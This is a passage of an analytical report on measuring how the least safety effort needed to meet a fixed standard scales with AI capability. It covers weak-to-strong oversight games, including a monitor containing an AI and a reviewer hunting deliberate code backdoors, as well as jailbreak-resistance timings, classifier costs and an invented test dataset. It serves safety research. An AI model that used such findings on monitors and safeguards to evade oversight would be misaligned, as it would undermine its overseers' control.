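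The later start date for the pause depends partly on how Gan spaces the index, since knowledge loses the same proportion of its value with each equal step in F. Full-speed development covers only about 18 percent of the index in its first nine months, so most of that loss comes afterward. If knowledge went out of date evenly over the months of full-speed development, the best start date could be different. But delaying the pause from the start until month 9.2 lowers risk by only about three percentage points in this case, so a regulator unsure of the curve would add little risk by starting early. The limit on monthly risk could also rule out a late start, because risk might exceed the limit before the pause begins.

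The shape of the curve can matter to a developer setting a rule for its safety budgets, but a developer funding safety for its next system needs only the requirement for that system. Deciding where to take the compute from depends on the harm done by taking a little more from each source. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also by Gan, compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. In the baseline, taking it from capability research does less harm if customers would get less than 63.5 percent of compute once development is complete. This threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 or 25 percent, but it rises with the size of the safety program because customers lose more with each further unit taken from them.

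A budget rule that covers many future systems needs a curve. Li and colleagues calculate what share of research labor would have to leave capability work to turn an intelligence explosion into exponential growth. The share is 47 percent at ten times today's capability and 85 percent at a thousand times. Suppose a law set those two shares and required the shares between them to follow a straight line. At a hundred times today's capability, the required share would be 66 percent if the line used the logarithm of capability and about 50 percent if it used capability itself. The model gives 72 percent, so either version of the law would divert too little labor at that point, even though both match the model at the other two levels.

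## What has been measured and what would test the claim

Researchers have measured how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones, how long safeguards withstand attacks by experts, and how much compute some safeguards use. They have not measured R(C), the least effort that meets a fixed safety standard, at several levels of capability, but their work does show what measuring it would involve.

### Overseers and the models they oversee

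Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side oversees the other. In Mafia, a party game, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer checks a program for a deliberate flaw, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to contain an AI in a simulated company. Each model received one rating for its play as overseer, E_G, and another for its play on the overseen side, E_H. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

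$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give a 50 percent chance. An overseer rated 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10, or about 9 percent.

Engels and colleagues then plotted both ratings against the model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected each curve to be flat for models too weak to play, to slope upward in the middle, and to flatten again when further ability no longer helps. A simple counting game showed all three phases. The slopes for the oversight games differed widely.

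| Game | Overseer's slope | Overseen model's slope | Oversight success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | steeper of the two | positive | 13.5% |
| Debate | positive | near zero | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | nearly flat | steep | 10.0% |
| Wargames | positive | near zero | 9.4% |

Wargames has the lowest success rate even though its slopes favor the overseer. The slopes measure how the contest changes as models improve, while the success rate also depends on which side starts ahead. In Backdoor Code, stronger models completed the assignment more often, but when they did, they were no more likely to escape detection. The steep slope may therefore reflect programming skill more than skill at deception.

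The success rates in the last column are for a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. If both slopes equal 1, the chance that a chain of n steps succeeds is

$$p(n) = \left(1+10^{\left(\Delta_{\text{game}}-\Delta_{\text{general}}+\Delta_{\text{general}}/n\right)/400}\right)^{-n},$$

where Δ_general is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and Δ_game is the final model's rating lead over the first overseer in the game. With gaps of 500 and 300 points, one step succeeds 15 percent of the time, two steps 18 percent and three steps 16 percent. A developer whose standard required 99 percent could not reach it with any number of steps, so the required effort would be infinite for this method alone.

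The figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the general ratings of the models in the study ran only from 1,103 to 1,377. The forecasts assume that the sloping lines continue beyond that range. Engels and colleagues also treat the middle part of each curve as straight for simplicity, so their fits can't show whether the relationship bends there.

### The ratio of the two slopes

Nothing guarantees that equal gaps in Chatbot Arena ratings are equal gains in ability, so the size of each slope depends on the choice of scale. The ratio of the slopes doesn't, as long as both are slopes at the same ability. Let g be general ability and y = φ(g) any increasing rescaling of it. Rescaling divides both slopes by φ′(g), which cancels:

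$$\frac{dE_H/dy}{dE_G/dy} = \frac{(dE_H/dg)/\varphi'(g)}{(dE_G/dg)/\varphi'(g)} = \frac{dE_H/dg}{dE_G/dg}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that when an overseer and an overseen model of equal ability both improve slightly, the overseen model gains more. A developer that uses its latest model to monitor other copies of the same model could therefore use the ratio to check whether the monitoring is getting weaker, without having to choose a capability scale.

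The result does not extend to an overseer weaker than the model it oversees. Suppose both slopes are 1, the overseer's general rating is 1,200 and the overseen model's is 1,600. If an analyst replaces each general rating g with 10^(g/400), the new scale stretches the region around 1,600 ten times as much as the region around 1,200, and the ratio falls from 1 to 0.1. This limit is serious because people worry most about weak overseers and strong models.

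Even at equal ability, the ratio shows only whether the requirement rises. In a hypothetical case, each tenfold increase in an overseer's compute adds 200 points to its rating, and the overseen model's slope is 0.5 greater than the overseer's. Each additional 100 points of general ability then puts the overseer another 50 points behind, and it needs about 1.8 times as much compute (10^(50/200)) to catch up. Required compute grows exponentially with the general rating, so it is convex on that scale. The same requirement is a straight line when plotted against 10^(g/400), where g is the general rating.

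*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) used newer models and a different design, comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. Debate helped when the judge's capability was above a threshold, as Claude Opus 4.5's was when it judged debates by the stronger Opus 4.6. The threshold, which the same judges exceed on every capability scale, resembles the end of the first flat part of the curve in Engels and colleagues' model.

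*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors. They fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best achievable accuracy. The study detected no tendency for more capable models to do better, but with nine models it could have detected only a strong tendency. The same models scored almost 100 percent once the researchers told them what to compare. If other oversight failures are like this one, fixing them may require better instructions rather than effort that grows with capability.

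### Costs that rise and costs that fall

Experts need more time to break the safeguards on newer models, and calibrating tests with long tasks also takes more human time for these models. One family of safeguards now uses less compute.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that overrides a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the expert effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the technology news site UKTN (2025). The comparison covers biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended areas. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that safeguards vary greatly between developers and types of request. AISI has found a way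 past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

This result shows that the defense improved, because the hours measure the attackers' effort. An analyst could easily misread it as a steep safety requirement. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles roughly every eight months, so it grows about 1.7 times in six months. Dividing the logarithm of 40 by the logarithm of 1.7 gives an elasticity of about 7. Estimating the requirement would also take a measure of the defenders' effort. If the second developer had worked 100 times as hard as the first, defensive effort would have grown faster than the 40-fold rise in attackers' hours. If it had worked only twice as hard, defensive effort would have grown much more slowly.

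The best record of a safeguard's running cost comes from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks but used a lot of compute and refused too many harmless requests. According to Anthropic, an updated version added 23.7 percent to compute costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) notes that these drawbacks limited the system's practical use.

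The next generation sends all traffic through a classifier that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold reduction in compute and a refusal rate of 0.05 percent. The reduction is relative to a different classifier that the researchers built as a baseline, not to the earlier version that added 23.7 percent. The new system still uses less compute than that version unless the baseline used more than nine times as much compute as the model it protected, which seems unlikely.

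This is the clearest sign of safety overhead falling as models improve, though it doesn't show that R(C) falls. The classifiers improved along with the models, and Anthropic describes the new version as more robust, so neither the method nor the standard stayed fixed. The percentage also leaves out the research behind the classifiers, and it depends on how much compute the model itself uses. A classifier that uses 1 unit per request adds 25 percent to a model that uses 4 units. If it worked equally well on a larger model that used 20 units, it would still use 1 unit but add only 5 percent.

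The human work needed for testing, by contrast, grows with the length of the tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains that the tasks in METR's original suite take people from one second to 16 hours. Measuring how long a task takes requires paying people to do it. If three people complete each of 20 tasks, one-hour tasks need 60 hours of work and 16-hour tasks need 960. Tasks of 160 hours, about a working month, would need 9,600 hours, or nearly five researcher-years. Failed attempts and the time spent writing the tasks would add to this.

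By this arithmetic, human time grows in proportion to task horizon, but exponentially with a capability index on which every ten points quadruple the horizon. The time actually needed may rise faster than either calculation implies, because most months-long work requires collaboration, whereas all the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained (METR, 2026). A developer can avoid much of this work by estimating how long tasks take, as METR did for most of its longest ones, but the resulting horizons are less reliable.

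### What a test would require

A test has to begin with a fixed safety standard. For safeguards, the standard might be that experts given a full working week fail to break them in at least 19 of 20 attempts. If a successful attack on a stronger model does more damage, the permitted rate of successful attacks should fall according to a rule the researchers write down beforehand.

The test also needs at least three levels of capability. A straight line, a convex curve and a concave curve can all pass through the same two points, so AISI's two models couldn't reveal a bend even if the defenders' effort were known. Three points can reveal a bend, but a flexible three-parameter formula can fit them perfectly, so checking the formula requires a fourth point.

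For each system, researchers would then look for the least effort that meets the standard. Several teams would protect the same system with different budgets, and researchers would estimate that the requirement lies between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that succeeded. Only the upper end of that range is a strict limit, since a better team might have succeeded with less. The estimate would still be much closer to R(C) than a company's safety budget is.

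*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly distinguishes oversight demand, the amount of oversight an AI research process needs, from the oversight a company achieves. It focuses on changes in demand instead of the absolute level. Changes are enough to test for convexity, because subtraction cancels any fixed amount of unrecorded work common to all the systems. Calculating elasticity also requires the total.

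All the teams should use the methods available on one date, including on older models that developers have kept. Otherwise, better methods could hide an increase in the difficulty of making models safe. The teams would only need to run the older models and try to make them safe again. Automated alignment researchers might make the many attempts affordable on small models.

Trying several budgets also shows how quickly extra effort reduces the risk at each level of capability. Li and colleagues argue that the returns to labor in oversight research, and the rate at which that research gets harder, are worth measuring along with its budget. Their model of an intelligence explosion depends on both quantities, which can't be determined from budgets alone.

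The researchers should report effort in both people and compute. In one set of trials, they would hold safety compute fixed and find the fewest researcher-years that suffice. In the other, they would hold researcher-years fixed and find the least compute that suffices. The human side has received less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated research produces.

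Before collecting data, the researchers should publish the capability scales they will use, the functional form they expect, and the result that would make them abandon it. An analyst who picks the scale afterward can usually find one on which the curve bends the desired way.

### A worked example

With three systems, checking for convexity takes one comparison. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be their positions on a capability scale and R₁, R₂ and R₃ the least effort each needs. If effort rises at the first step, the requirement is convex across the three systems when

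$$\frac{R_3-R_2}{R_2-R_1} > \frac{x_3-x_2}{x_2-x_1}.$$

The left side is the second step in effort divided by the first, and the right side is the same ratio for capability. Changing the capability scale affects only the right side, so the same effort ratio can be compared with the capability ratio on every scale on the list.

In this invented dataset, researchers chose five capability scales in advance. They held safety compute at 200 units while searching for the least labor, and labor at 50 researcher-years while searching for the least compute.

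| Measure | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Second step ÷ first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 20% | 50% | 75% | 0.83 |
| Capability index | 150 | 160 | 170 | 1 |
| Yearly revenue ($ billion) | 10 | 22 | 50 | 2.3 |
| Training compute (relative) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Task horizon (hours) | 2 | 8 | 32 | 4 |
| **Least researcher-years** | 10 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| **Least safety compute (units)** | 10 | 30 | 150 | 6 |

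The requirement in safety compute is convex on all five capability scales, because its ratio of 6 is larger than every capability ratio. The requirement in researcher-years has a ratio of 2, so it is convex against the benchmark score and the index but concave against revenue, training compute and task horizon. Describing the researcher-year requirement as convex or concave is therefore meaningless without specifying the capability scale.

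Measurement error can weaken the robust verdict. If each safety compute figure could be off by 10 percent, the effort ratio could be as low as 4.25, which is still above 4. With errors of 20 percent, it could be as low as 3, and the verdict on the task-horizon scale would be uncertain. That verdict would also change if system 3's true horizon were above 44 hours rather than 32, because the requirement in compute would then be concave on that scale. METR's published intervals for the longest horizons are wide enough to allow errors of that size.

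The same data can count as superlinear or sublinear, depending on the units and the definition of "superlinear". From system 1 to system 3, the requirement in researcher-years has an average elasticity of 0.86 against revenue, 0.63 against training compute and 0.5 against task horizon, so it is sublinear on all three ratio scales. The requirement in safety compute has average elasticities of 1.68, 1.23 and 0.98, so it is superlinear against revenue and training compute but slightly sublinear against task horizon, the fastest-growing measure. A researcher who hadn't said in advance whether "superlinear" meant a convex curve or an elasticity above 1 could report either answer for either unit.

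The data can also contradict the predicted functional form. A power law in training compute implies that required effort rises by the same factor each time training compute triples. Researcher-years double with both triplings, as a power law requires. Safety compute rises threefold and then fivefold, so a power-law prediction for it would be wrong, even though the curve is convex.

### Results that would count against convexity

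The simplest evidence against the claim would be a safeguard that keeps meeting the standard on stronger systems with no extra effort, since the requirement would then be flat on every scale. Effort that rose by ever smaller amounts could also count against convexity. If the minimum researcher-years in the example had been 10, 20 and 26, the second increase would be 0.6 times the first. That is below even the benchmark's ratio of 0.83, so the curve would be concave on all five scales.

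A fourth system could break a pattern set by the first three. Suppose it scores 180 on the index and has revenue of 110 billion dollars, 27 units of training compute and a horizon of 128 hours. The requirement in safety compute remains convex only if the fourth system needs more safety compute than a straight line through systems 2 and 3 would predict.

| Scale | Safety compute predicted by the straight line |
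|---|---|
| Capability index | 270 |
| Yearly revenue | 407 |
| Training compute | 510 |
| Task horizon | 630 |

If the fourth system needed 350 units, the requirement would still be convex against the index, but no longer against revenue, training compute or horizon. The claim that it is convex on all four scales would then be false.

Convexity is a claim about how the least effort needed to keep risk at a fixed level changes with capability. A more efficient method, a falling error rate or slower growth in safety budgets doesn't show this, so none of them would by itself count against convexity.

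Defenders of the claim could also reply to a flat curve by saying that the hard part begins with systems stronger than any tested. The alignment difficulty scale gives them some reason to say this, since it predicts a change when good behavior stops being good evidence. But they should say beforehand how to recognize that point, perhaps as the first system that can reliably tell a test from real use. Otherwise, no result from existing systems could count against the claim.

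### Why rare catastrophic failures resist the test

The test works less well for the worst failures, because they are both rare and unacceptable. Engels and colleagues cite an American limit for aircraft of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours. By the earlier formula for trials without failures, showing that an AI system met a limit of one failure per 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without a failure. Searching for the least effort needed would multiply this. Testing three systems at five budgets each could take 4.5 million hours, and researchers would have to repeat the search for the second unit of effort.

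The search needs failures as well as clean trials. To show that a smaller budget is too small, researchers have to see the system fail too often, which they can't allow when the failure is a catastrophe. They have to study milder failures in contained settings instead, and the curve for the effort needed to prevent those may have a different shape from the curve for catastrophes.

Small mistakes in the tests also become important at low failure rates. METR notes that if errors in the tasks or their scoring capped every model's success rate at 98 percent, the length of task that a model completes 99 percent of the time would be measured as zero for all of them. Similarly, if the graders in a safety test wrongly record one safe result in a thousand as a failure, no amount of safety work can bring the measured failure rate down to one in a million. If they overlook real failures, a budget that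 is far too small can appear to be enough.

Extrapolating from common failures is risky too. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of failures with one unit of compute and 99 percent with two. A developer might infer that each further unit will cut the remaining failures tenfold, so that six units would miss only one failure in a million. But if the monitor can't detect the kind of failure that makes up the last 1 percent, more compute won't help, and the requirement will rise abruptly at a standard stricter than any tested.

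Engineers often estimate the likelihood of rare accidents by measuring parts of a system separately and combining the results. Three safeguards that each miss one failure in a hundred would together miss one in a million if they failed independently, but almost one in a hundred if anything that defeats one usually defeats the others. A more capable system might be better at finding a weakness that all three share, so the combined protection could weaken even while each safeguard still passed its own tests.
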